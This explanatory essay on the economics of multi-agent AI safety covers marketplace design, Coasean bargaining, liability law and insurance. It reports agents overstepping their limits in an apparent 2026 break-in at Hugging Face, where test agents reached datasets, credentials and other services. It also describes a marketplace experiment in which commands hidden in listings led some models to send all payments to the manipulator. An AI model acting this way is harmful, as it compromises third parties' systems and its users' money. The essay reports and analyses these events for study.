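A charge of 37.5 cents per query produces the highest joint value, because it equals what one more query costs the other three companies at the resulting level of use. But the companies end up with less than before, because the operator keeps the money. If the operator paid each company a fixed 469 cents a minute, each would have 625 cents a minute, compared with 400 before the charge. An operator that wants the most revenue will keep the money and raise the charge to 50 cents. Competition from other databases would limit the charge, but it is weak where everyone needs the same data.

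Deposits can deter deliberate harm. Suppose an agent could gain $2,000 by cheating on a task and has a 25 percent chance of getting caught. If getting caught means losing a $10,000 deposit, the expected loss from cheating is $2,500, which is more than the gain, so the agent stays honest. But if the marketplace also wrongly confiscates the deposit on 2 percent of honest tasks, an honest agent loses an average of $200 per task, and one that earns only $150 per task will leave.

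*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that an independent AI system judge whether an agent was malicious or negligent. It acknowledges that agents may try to manipulate the judge, and that powerful companies or the agents themselves might capture the central systems that enforce the rules.

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) tested similar rules in simulations with simple scripted agents. Strict rules reduced the total benefit from trading by more than 40 percent without making the interactions safer. The scenario with strict rules also had an extra opportunistic agent and a hostile one, so the rules may not explain the whole loss.

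In another test, Aiersilan and Savitt charged agents for the harm they caused. The total benefit fell from 262 to −67, and the interactions remained just as harmful. The scripted agents could not respond to the charge by taking more care, so the result does not contradict the case for making firms internalise costs. It does suggest that a charge may fail when an operator's members do not understand it or cannot change their agents. In related experiments that combined the charge with rules that adapted to agents' behaviour, harm fell and benefits rose.

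### Experimental markets with agents on both sides

Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market to test language-model agents. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer's agent had to find everything the customer wanted at the lowest price. It could search the market, question businesses, receive offers and pay.

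When the market showed each agent the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. They did worse with an ordinary text search, and worse still with longer lists. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market, customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the list.

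Agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, choosing it between 60 and 100 percent of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. A restaurant in such a market gains more by replying quickly than by cutting its prices.

The operator could fix this by holding offers back and showing them all together. However, it could also profit from this weakness in its customers' agents by selling the first place. If the first offer wins 80 percent of the time and a later one wins 5 percent, a restaurant that earns $5 per sale could justify paying up to $3.75 per customer to be first.

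Some businesses in the experiment tried to manipulate buyers with invented awards, fake reviews or commands hidden in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, but hidden commands often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the manipulator. A marketplace operator can check a restaurant's award once for all customers, so that each customer's agent doesn't have to check it separately.

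These models date from 2025, and newer ones may choose better. The agents also never learned from earlier purchases, so the experiment could not show whether a reputation system would have driven out the dishonest businesses.

Rohit and Imas, in *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, tested whether agents could trade without an organised market. Each agent began with one good and wanted another. Barter worked well with only a few agents, but with 8 to 12, fewer than half the trades succeeded. A central planner helped slightly, and letting agents issue IOUs did not help much. The agents never began to use the IOUs as money, although they could explain why doing so would be sensible. When the researchers supplied money and an exchange where agents could post bids and offers, the success rate rose to 100 percent.

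The exchange in this experiment worked perfectly and did not have to earn a profit. A real operator would have to build one and would expect a return. Still, the experiment suggests that capable agents do not automatically create the institutions they need, even when all of them would benefit.

### Coase's argument, step by step

People harmed by a marketplace's members may be able to bargain with them directly. In 1960, the economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining cost nothing. The argument needs four premises:

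1. The law is clear about whether the owner may carry on or the neighbour may stop the activity.
2. The people affected can find one another, negotiate and enforce a deal at no cost.
3. They know what the activity is worth to each of them.
4. They never let a deal fall through if it would benefit them all.

Suppose a workshop's night shift is worth $4,000 to its owner and costs one neighbour $10,000 in lost sleep. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the owner will not pay the $10,000 or more needed to buy it, so the night shift stops. If the owner has a right to make noise, the neighbour can pay, say, $7,000 to end it, and both are better off. The night shift stops in either case, and the law determines only whether the neighbour has to pay.

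Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues that AI agents could make the second premise nearly true. In an example from *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier), a delivery truck's agent is charged more to enter a street where a child has asthma, so it either pays the residents or takes another route. If someone needs to get to hospital, the residents' agents drop the price to zero. Krier recognises that Coase treated costless bargaining as a benchmark, not a description of real life.

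The British research agency ARIA likewise says that AI is "collapsing" the costs of making such deals. Shahidi and colleagues agree that agents will greatly reduce the costs of searching, negotiating and writing contracts. But they add that the overall result could still be poor, even if each person gains by using an agent. For example, messages that take little effort to send can overwhelm their recipients. They consider the net effect on welfare an open empirical question.

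### A thousand neighbours

Suppose the night shift instead costs 1,000 neighbours $10 each and the owner has the right to continue. Stopping it would still save the neighbours $10,000 and cost the owner $4,000. If it took $20 of a lawyer's time to sign up each neighbour, organising them would cost $20,000, more than the $6,000 they and the owner could gain. An agent that did it for ten cents per neighbour would reduce the cost to $100, which might make possible a deal that nobody would have attempted before.

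The neighbours still have to decide who pays. Suppose each may contribute $5, and the owner stops if at least 800 do. If fewer do, the contributors get their money back. A neighbour's $5 changes the outcome only if exactly 799 others contribute. If each of the others has an 80 percent chance of contributing, the chance of this is about 3 percent. There is a 49 percent chance that at least 800 others will contribute, in which case the neighbour could have had the same quiet without paying.

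On average, the neighbour gains about 16 cents by contributing and wastes about $2.50. A loyal agent would therefore advise its user not to contribute, as would the other 999 agents. Krier suggests that the agents of 10,000 residents could solve their collective-action problem by forming a coalition almost instantly, but speed does not remove the problem, because each resident still does better if the others pay.

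The neighbours could sign a contract that takes effect only if all 1,000 contribute. Nobody could then benefit without paying. But if each neighbour has a 1 percent chance of refusing, perhaps because the noise doesn't bother them or they hope for a better offer, the chance that everyone signs is about 1 in 23,000.

A right to quiet would remove this difficulty. The owner would have to pay at least $10,000 for the neighbours' consent, so the night shift would stop without bargaining. But the same right could block a night shift worth $16,000, which ought to continue. The owner could afford to pay each neighbour $10, but if two of them demanded $3,500 each and the rest accepted $10, the total would be $16,980 and the deal would fail.

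Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each resident privately states the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these numbers into one offer. Krier argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, because everyone receives the same price, but this is true only if no member's number can affect that price. If everyone must consent, the price has to match the highest number. A neighbour who would accept $10 but says $15 then raises everyone's payment to $15, and the owner still agrees because the total is only $15,000.

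Krier also suggests taxing people on the price they claim. With an annual tax of 1 percent, someone who demanded $3,500 would pay $35 a year to keep a right worth $10 to them. This would discourage exaggeration, but a resident who planned to hold out would not join a voluntary club that charged the tax. Someone with the power to make everyone join, such as a local government, would have to impose it.

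### Secrets at the bargaining table

Even with perfect negotiators, two parties can miss a deal that would benefit both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side's value is private and nobody knows in advance whether a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy.

Suppose the workshop has one neighbour again. The owner's profit from the night shift and the neighbour's loss from it are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $4,000, and each person knows only their own figure. Both have a reason to bluff, since the neighbour wants to pay less and the owner wants to receive more. The best possible voluntary procedure produces a deal only if the neighbour's loss exceeds the owner's profit by at least $1,000.

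For example, the two might submit sealed prices and split the difference if the neighbour's offer is at least as high as the owner's demand. If the neighbour would lose $2,500 and the owner earns $2,000, a deal would create $500 of value. But in the best-performing equilibrium, the neighbour offers $2,000 and the owner demands about $2,333, so they fail to agree. About 44 percent of worthwhile deals fail this way, but they are the least valuable ones, so the parties lose only about 16 percent of the possible gain.

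The proof applies to AI agents as well as to people because it does not depend on negotiating skill. Agents could do better only if they could credibly reveal their users' values. *Virtual Agent Economies* discusses a cryptographic method that lets a buyer's agent prove that the buyer has enough money without revealing the full budget. The method requires a fact that someone can verify, such as a bank balance, and nobody can verify how much a person minds losing sleep.

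Users may not know their own preferences. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house, where the owner mostly cares about price and speed, with buying one, where dozens of features matter. Small errors in describing such complicated preferences can lead an agent to a poor deal.

In *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, Andrei and Garlappi (2025) propose a system that does not require anyone to disclose private information. Each party pays or receives money based on how its action differs from the market average and on what the public can later observe about the overall result. The paper presents this as regulation, and an authority would need to collect the payments.

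### Who owns what is for sale?

Coase's first premise fails when the law is unclear, as it is for the use of copyrighted work to train AI models. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* counts about 280 licensing deals between copyright owners and AI companies by April 2026. OpenAI's deal with News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million. Many other owners sued in the same period, including the *New York Times*, which had first considered a deal with OpenAI.

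Differing views of the law can explain why some parties make a deal and others go to court. Suppose a publisher would receive $10 million if it won a lawsuit against a developer, and each side would spend $1 million on lawyers. If both think the publisher has an even chance, it expects to gain $4 million by suing and the developer expects to lose $6 million, so both would prefer a settlement between those amounts. But if the publisher thinks its chance of winning is 70 percent and the developer thinks it is 30 percent, the publisher will not accept less than $6 million and the developer will not pay more than $4 million. Cheaper negotiation would not help them agree, but a court ruling that settled the law might.

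Who starts with a right also affects who becomes richer. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who needs cash and so sells pollution rights cheaply to a factory. The sale does not prove that the pollution matters little to the farmer. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents could spend on shared resources such as computing power. In a successful auction, no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. But users with better agents might still bid more skilfully, and people without agents would get nothing.

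Krier accepts that the state must define these rights and enforce contracts. He also excludes catastrophic risks from bargaining. Someone who plans to release a deadly pathogen is not interested in bargaining, and the victims could not collect compensation afterwards.

### Agents that cannot agree on what is fair

AI systems that bargain for governments or large companies might also fail to reach agreements that both sides badly need. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that this could happen even if each system is highly intelligent and faithful to its own side. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet governments both wanted to avoid nuclear war but came close to one.

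Suppose two systems must divide territory worth 100. One refuses to accept less than half, because it considers equal shares fair. The other insists on 60, because its side contributed more. Their demands add up to 110, so they fight, and the conflict destroys 80 of the 100. If they split the remainder equally, each gets 10, whereas accepting the other's demand would have given the first system 40 or the second 50.

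Either system could avoid the fight by giving in. But a system that always gives in invites others to exploit it, so its developer may train it to reject unfair offers. The systems may also disagree about facts. If one makes a threat and the other wrongly believes it is a bluff, both can end up in a fight neither wanted.

According to the article, systems left to agree on a common idea of fairness later would first have to bargain over which idea to use, because each favours one side. They might then need a further rule to settle that dispute. The article acknowledges that sufficiently reasonable systems might reach agreement by discussion, but argues that nothing guarantees developers will build them that way.

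Developers may find it easier to agree on a rule in advance. Suppose one rule would split 100 as 60 and 40 and another as 40 and 60, but neither developer knows which rule will favor its system. Each then expects 50 from either rule and has no reason to fight over the choice. Once a real dispute arises, both developers will know which rule gives them more.

The developers could agree on common training methods or instructions for bargaining, or build a single system together. A single system would eliminate bargaining between separate systems but would require the developers to share control. Common methods are easier to arrange and largely self-enforcing, since a developer that abandons them exposes its own system to conflict. The article therefore describes common methods as somewhat more likely, but a joint system as preferable.

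Either agreement could still fail. Developers may be unaware of the problem or think they know which rule would favour them. In a close race, both may commit to their training methods before either knows what the other has chosen. The situation then resembles the choice between two companies' protocols, but a mismatch would be much worse.

Different developers' systems might be compatible by accident if they learn similar ideas of fairness from similar data. The uniformity that makes many agents fail at once could then help them agree. But small differences in training can make systems incompatible even when the method is the same, so developers would have to test their systems together. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests joint training environments and tournaments, or a requirement to test each new system against existing ones before release. Such a requirement would make later developers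 adapt to the first system, which could give every developer another reason to rush its release.

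## Liability and insurance for harm caused by several parties

Bargaining protects only people who can take part in it, but liability law can also protect outsiders by letting people who are harmed claim compensation from whoever caused the harm. A firm that expects to pay has a reason to take care beforehand, even if it never deals with its victims. In the earlier example of a deployer choosing how much to spend on care, liability raises *s*, the share of the harm that the deployer bears.

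### When a firm expects to pay

The legal economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 why liability alone may give firms too little reason to take care. His analysis implies that liability works well only when someone can trace the harm to the firm that caused it, the victim sues, and the firm can pay.

Suppose a deployer's agents cause $10 million of harm. The victims have a 50 percent chance of being able to prove whose agents were responsible, and a 60 percent chance of suing if they can. The deployer expects to pay $3 million, so *s* is 0.3. A court could make up the difference by awarding $33.3 million whenever the victims win, since 30 percent of that is about $10 million, but this works only if the deployer can pay the full award.

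A firm that cannot pay the full damages is judgment-proof. A firm worth $1 billion that causes $10 billion of harm can pay at most a tenth of the damages. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of such an accident from 2 to 1 percent. The precaution saves society an average of $100 million a year but saves the firm only $10 million, so the firm does not buy it. The firm also gains nothing by limiting the damage to $2 billion, because it would still lose everything it owns.

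Some firms choose to be judgment-proof. A company worth $50 billion can run its riskiest agents through a subsidiary worth $10 million, and courts usually let victims claim only what the subsidiary owns.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less care than the court considers reasonable.

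In the earlier example, a deployer that bears the whole harm, as it would under strict liability, spends $9,000 on care, and $10,000 of expected harm remains. Under negligence, it also spends $9,000 if the court sets that amount as the standard of care, because meeting the standard frees it from liability.

The two rules differ in who bears the remaining $10,000 of expected harm. Suppose the deployer earns $15,000 from the agent before these costs. It would run the agent under negligence, where it makes a profit of $6,000, but not under strict liability, where it would lose $4,000. The agent costs society $19,000 in care and expected harm, which is more than it earns. Firms can therefore run too many agents under negligence, even if they run each one carefully.

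Negligence works better than strict liability when the deployer expects to pay only part of the damages. If it expects to pay 30% of them, strict liability leads it to spend only about $4,500 on care. Under negligence, falling short of the standard would cost it at least $9,950 in care and expected damages, so it spends the $9,000 needed to meet the standard and owes nothing. In this example, negligence produces full care as long as the deployer's share of the damages is above a quarter.

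But a court can apply negligence only if it can find out what the deployer did and decide what the deployer should have done. That is difficult for a new technology. For example, courts have had little chance to decide how often a company should check its purchasing agent's orders.

### Dividing a loss among three parties

Suppose a property company uses an agent to buy smoke alarms for its flats. The agent runs on a developer's model. A wholesaler's agent falsely claims that the alarms passed a safety test, the buyer's agent accepts the claim, and nobody checks it. The alarms fail during a fire, which causes $1 million of harm to tenants.

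A court attributes 20 percent of the harm to the developer, 30 percent to the property company (the deployer) and 50 percent to the wholesaler (the counterparty). The developer took reasonable care, but the other two did not. The wholesaler has only $100,000.

Under *proportionate liability*, each liable party owes only its own share. Under *joint liability*, the tenants can collect the full amount from any liable party, which can then try to recover the others' shares. The table shows who ends up bearing the loss if the parties that can pay split the wholesaler's unpaid share in proportion to their own shares.

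| Rule | Developer | Property company | Wholesaler | Tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, proportionate | 0 | 375 | 100 | 525 |
| Negligence, joint | 0 | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Strict liability, proportionate | 200 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Strict liability, joint | 360 | 540 | 100 | 0 |

*All amounts in thousands of dollars.*

If such a fire has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the property company expects to lose between $3,000 and $9,000 a year, depending on the rule. The wholesaler pays $100,000 under all four rules, which is no more than a tenth of the harm.

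Joint liability gives the property company a reason to find out whether the wholesaler is careful and able to pay, which it can do much more easily than the tenants. However, the company may also stop buying from small suppliers altogether, including careful ones.

A negligence rule can also solve the problem in the earlier customs declaration example, where two companies each skipped a worthwhile check because they split the penalty. Suppose errors instead harm a customer, with an expected loss of $4,000 if neither company runs its check, $2,500 if one does and $1,000 if both do. Each check costs $1,000.

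If only careless companies pay, a company that runs its check owes nothing, while one that skips it expects to pay $2,500 if the other company ran its check and $2,000 if it did not. Both companies therefore run their checks. This works only if the court can tell which companies ran their checks, so companies have to keep reliable records of what their agents did.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

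The best-known test of these ideas is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, so nobody had to divide the blame between two parties.

Hugging Face was the main victim. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to credentials for its services. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents also reached five customer datasets. OpenAI later found that its agents had breached four other services.

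OpenAI bore some of the cost itself. Forlini (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that the company used 3 million hours of processor time to investigate. Three experts valued this at between $4 million and $15 million, with about $7 million a likely figure. Some of it may have come from OpenAI's existing research budget, which would have delayed other work. OpenAI also had its reputation to protect, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

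Hugging Face had to detect and respond to the intrusion. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing and complete records of the agents' actions. OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Delangue was not suing. He had said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

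OpenAI could clearly afford to pay. Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent was worth roughly $135 billion in October 2025, which implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. It was less certain that the harm could be traced to OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The missing condition was a lawsuit by Hugging Face. A private settlement might have compensated it, but other companies would have learned little from the settlement about what the law requires of them.

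### What California's lawsuit could settle

A government can sue when the victims do not. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's non-profit foundation and the company it controls. The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that interferes with the rights of the public.

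In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, as described by Rijo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents.

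Bonta argues that people who rely on the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments, which is a claim about external costs. Much of the alleged harm fell on organisations with little reason to sue on their own. For example, RubyGems, which distributes shared code, stopped accepting new users for several days in May and removed more than 500 packages. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that Bonta also alleges that agents made about 17,000 edits to a site called DseWiki.

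The state has yet to prove any of this in court. OpenAI said in a statement that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the two OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000, far less than the company's investigation probably cost. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions recorded at Hugging Face counted, they would owe $88 million. Court-ordered changes could cost more than either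 penalty, especially if they slowed OpenAI's research.

The case could resolve whether an AI company's internal tests can amount to a public nuisance, and whether the company is liable for breaking public promises about monitoring. It is less likely to resolve how to divide a loss among firms whose agents interact. If OpenAI settles, it may change its practices without a judge deciding these questions. A trial court's decision would not bind other courts, though a ruling on appeal could.

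### Older American laws and new agents

American states have often responded to harm from AI by suing or investigating under laws written before agents existed. Boone reports that at least eight states have sued OpenAI over its chatbot. Florida's suit uses product liability and negligence law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

After the Hugging Face break-in, Alabama issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Fifteen states jointly demanded more transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

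A state can sue under existing law without waiting for legislators to agree on new rules. But firms may not learn how much care the law requires until years after an accident, and it is unclear how some of these laws apply to agents.

One doubt concerns intent. In September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the break-in. The suit relies partly on California's anti-hacking law and seeks an order against further unauthorised access, but no damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

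The anti-hacking law applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission. OpenAI's staff have stressed that the company did not intend what the agents did, so a court may have to decide what OpenAI knew. Another California law, AB 316, bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm on its own. The plaintiff must still prove everything else, including that the defendant's conduct caused the harm. The defendant can also still argue that other parties share the blame, which matters when several firms' agents were involved.

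Another difficulty is that American negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial losses, meaning those without injury or property damage. In 2019, the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost only income because of a nearby gas leak. A restaurant that loses an evening's income because other people's agents filled it with unwanted bookings could face the same obstacle. Many of the harms interacting agents cause are financial, so a firm may owe nothing even when it is clear what its agent did.

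The states also divide losses differently. California uses joint liability for a victim's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but proportionate liability for pain and suffering. If half of the tenants' $1 million loss in the smoke-alarm example were pain and suffering, the careless property company and wholesaler would be jointly liable for $500,000. Each company would owe only its own share of the other $500,000, so much of the wholesaler's share would go unpaid.

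### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier. The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused what the system did unless the company proved otherwise. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each member state's national law.

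The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

Several of the directive's rules suit interacting agents. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or its link to the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is likely.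 These rules help victims trace harm, which is often the hardest condition to meet when several agents are involved.

But only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not property used only for professional purposes or any data used for them. Financial loss alone does not qualify. Tenants hurt in the smoke-alarm fire could sue the alarms' manufacturer, and also the developer if they could show that its software was defective and contributed to their injuries. They could usually sue the property company only under national law, because a business that merely uses a product is not its manufacturer.

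Hugging Face could not have used the directive, because it is a company and OpenAI was running an internal test rather than selling a product. The directive also gives manufacturers a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. Developers could try to use it for failures that appear only when many agents interact, which would weaken their incentive to look for such failures. But the defence depends on what anyone could have known, even if the developer did not look, so published research on these failures would make it harder to use.

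### When insurance makes firms more careful

Insurance helps ensure that victims receive the money they are owed. It may also make a firm less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite this problem. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer but did not fund the research.

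Insurers can make firms more careful by lowering premiums for good precautions, leaving firms to bear part of each loss, monitoring their conduct or refusing coverage. They can also pay for safety research. According to Trout, insurance reduces harm overall when these efforts outweigh moral hazard. Insurance has more room to reduce harm when firms would otherwise take too little care, as judgment-proof firms do.

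The $1 billion firm from the earlier example could spend $50 million a year to cut the annual chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 to 1 percent. Suppose an insurer charges a premium equal to its expected payout.

| Firm's insurance | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 60 |
| Full cover, and the insurer can check for the precaution | 200 | 150 |
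| Full cover, and the insurer cannot check | 200 | 250 |

*All amounts in millions of dollars. Costs include premiums and the firm's own expected losses.*

If the insurer can check for the precaution, the firm saves $50 million a year by taking it. If the insurer cannot check, it charges $200 million whether or not the firm takes the precaution, so the firm has no reason to take it. The insurer then spreads the risk among its customers without reducing it.

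The firm would buy full cover only if the law or a customer required it, because remaining uninsured costs it only $20 million. Most of what it saves by remaining uninsured comes from leaving its victims unpaid. If the firm's business earns less than $150 million a year before these costs, the requirement will put it out of business. Society would be better off, because the business costs more than it earns.

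Trout expects insurance to do more about catastrophes that hurt outsiders than about small accidents or accidents that hurt customers, for which market forces already give firms a reason to take care.

Insurers do not always succeed in reducing risk. Trout cites critics who found that some insurers set premiums too low in order to win business, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. An insurer also has less reason to fund safety research if its competitors can use the results for free.

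Trout therefore proposes that governments require the few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own together. Because the developers would pay for one another's accidents, they would have a reason to monitor each other, and no rival could use the insurer's research without paying. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer it owns entirely, since it would mostly be moving its own money around.

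Trout considers three main objections: nobody can price such unfamiliar risks, insurers might lobby for their own interests, and insurance might displace regulation. A single insurer would also have no competitor to expose its mistakes. If it underestimated a danger, every leading developer would receive the same wrong signal.

Trout also finds that this kind of insurance works best if the law makes one party liable for the whole loss, regardless of fault. In the smoke-alarm example, the developer would then owe the full $1 million. Its insurer would have a strong reason to improve the model, but the wholesaler would no longer lose anything by making false claims. Making one party liable therefore works better for disasters that the developer can prevent than for those that depend on how other firms use their agents.

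### What insurers cover, and why shared failures cost so much

Ordinary business insurance may not cover harm caused by agents. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts insurance forms, to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The exclusion is optional, so deployers have to check their own policies.

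Some insurers sell separate cover. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing a policy from the start-up Armilla that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This suits a chatbot that becomes less accurate, but it is less suitable for an agent that causes harm because of the other agents it interacts with, even though it performs as well as it did in the assessment.

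Agents that fail together are especially expensive to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000 in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and $13 million covers the claims in more than 99 percent of years. If the deployers all use the same AI model and always fail together, the insurer still pays $10 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in about one year in a hundred.

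To survive that year, the insurer has to keep about $917 million in reserve. If this money costs it 8 percent a year, it must charge each deployer about $8,300, compared with about $1,020 when losses are independent. Many deployers would not pay $8,300 to insure against an expected loss of $1,000.

The insurer could limit its total payout to, say, $100 million, but each deployer would then receive only $10,000 of its $100,000 loss in a shared failure. If the deployers could not pay the rest, victims would again bear part of the harm. An insurer could also charge less to deployers that use less common models, which would give deployers a reason to choose different models.

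### Requiring firms to show that they can pay

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that firms gain by deploying agents they have not properly checked, while everyone else shares the risk. It recommends liability rules that make firms pay for rare but very large losses, so that reckless firms do not drive careful ones out of the market. Firms that could not pay such losses could be required to buy insurance or provide a *financial guarantee*, such as a deposit or a bank's promise to pay victims if the firm cannot.

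The main objection is that these requirements favour large firms. Suppose every deployer needs a $100 million guarantee. A bank charges a large deployer 1 percent a year. That is $1 million, or $1 for each of its million customers. The bank charges 5 percent to a small deployer, which is more likely to fail. That deployer pays $5 million, or $500 for each of its 10,000 customers, and probably closes. If enough small deployers close, the survivors can raise their prices.

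A regulator could set each deployer's guarantee in proportion to its number of customers. The small deployer would then need a guarantee of only $1 million and would pay $50,000 a year, or $5 per customer. This is reasonable if the harm a deployer could cause grows with its size. But if a single agent could cause $100 million of harm, the smaller guarantee would leave 99 percent of it uncovered, and the small deployer would benefit from the weaker requirement by imposing risk on others.

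Small firms can reduce this disadvantage by pooling their guarantees. A hundred firms that each contribute $1 million can pay for one $100 million accident. Similarly, all American nuclear operators contribute if the cost of an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's own insurance.

Members of such a pool have a reason to exclude careless firms, though they might also exclude firms to limit competition. The pool can cover losses only up to what its members can pay, so a government that wants to prevent larger losses needs rules that apply before the harm occurs.

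## Research that no single firm has reason to fund

Insurers can reward only precautions they know to work, and courts can expect firms to take only precautions that someone has already developed. For many failures of interacting agents, nobody has developed effective precautions yet. Doing so requires researchers, computing power and access to several companies' agents, and whoever pays for the work may receive little of the benefit.

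### Why useful knowledge goes unfunded

The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 why firms may underfund research that benefits society. Knowledge can cost a lot to produce but almost nothing to reuse. Society gains most from a discovery if everyone can use it for free, but a firm that expects to give its discoveries away has little reason to look for them. Discoveries are also hard to sell, because a buyer can't judge what one is worth without learning what it is, and then no longer needs to pay for it.

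Firms partly solve this problem with patents and secrecy. A developer that finds a cheaper way to train models can keep the method secret and profit until rivals catch up. Secrecy works much less well for multi-party safety. Suppose a developer invents a reliable way for two companies' agents to check each other's factual claims. The developer gains nothing unless it persuades other firms to adopt the method, and charging them would slow adoption.

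### Ten firms and one test facility

The earlier example of a public good was published research that cost $3 million and saved each of ten firms $1 million, so no firm would pay for it alone. Suppose this research requires a facility where the ten firms' agents can interact under realistic conditions, and the firms try to share the cost.

If all ten shared the cost, each would pay $300,000, for a net gain of $700,000. But a firm that dropped out would still get the results, because the other nine would still build the facility for about $333,000 each. Firms therefore have a reason to keep leaving until four remain. Those four pay $750,000 each, for a net gain of $250,000. None of them has a reason to leave, because the remaining three would have to pay $1 million each and would gain nothing by building the facility.

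A group of four could therefore build the facility without outside help. But the six firms outside the group gain four times as much as its members, so every firm would rather be outside. They may all wait for years, each hoping that four others will build it.

An operator could instead keep the results private and charge for entry. But a facility for testing how different firms' agents interact is of little use to the first firm to join. Suppose each firm's benefit grows by about $111,000 for every other firm that takes part, reaching $1 million when all ten do. At an entry fee of $300,000, a firm will join only if it expects at least three others to join. The operator's customers therefore face a coordination game, and firms that don't join learn nothing from the tests.

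### How much of the value a firm can keep

Some kinds of research on multi-party safety are harder to fund than others. The table compares five kinds, assuming that each project costs $3 million and is worth $10 million to society. The amounts are invented, and only their order matters.

| Research | Value to the firm that pays | Value to everyone else | Smallest grant that would persuade the firm |
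|---|---|---|---|
| Making the firm's own agents cooperate | 8 | 2 | None |
| Defending its agents against other firms' agents | 4 | 6 | None |
| Testing mixed populations of agents | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Measuring harm across a whole population of agents | 0.2 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
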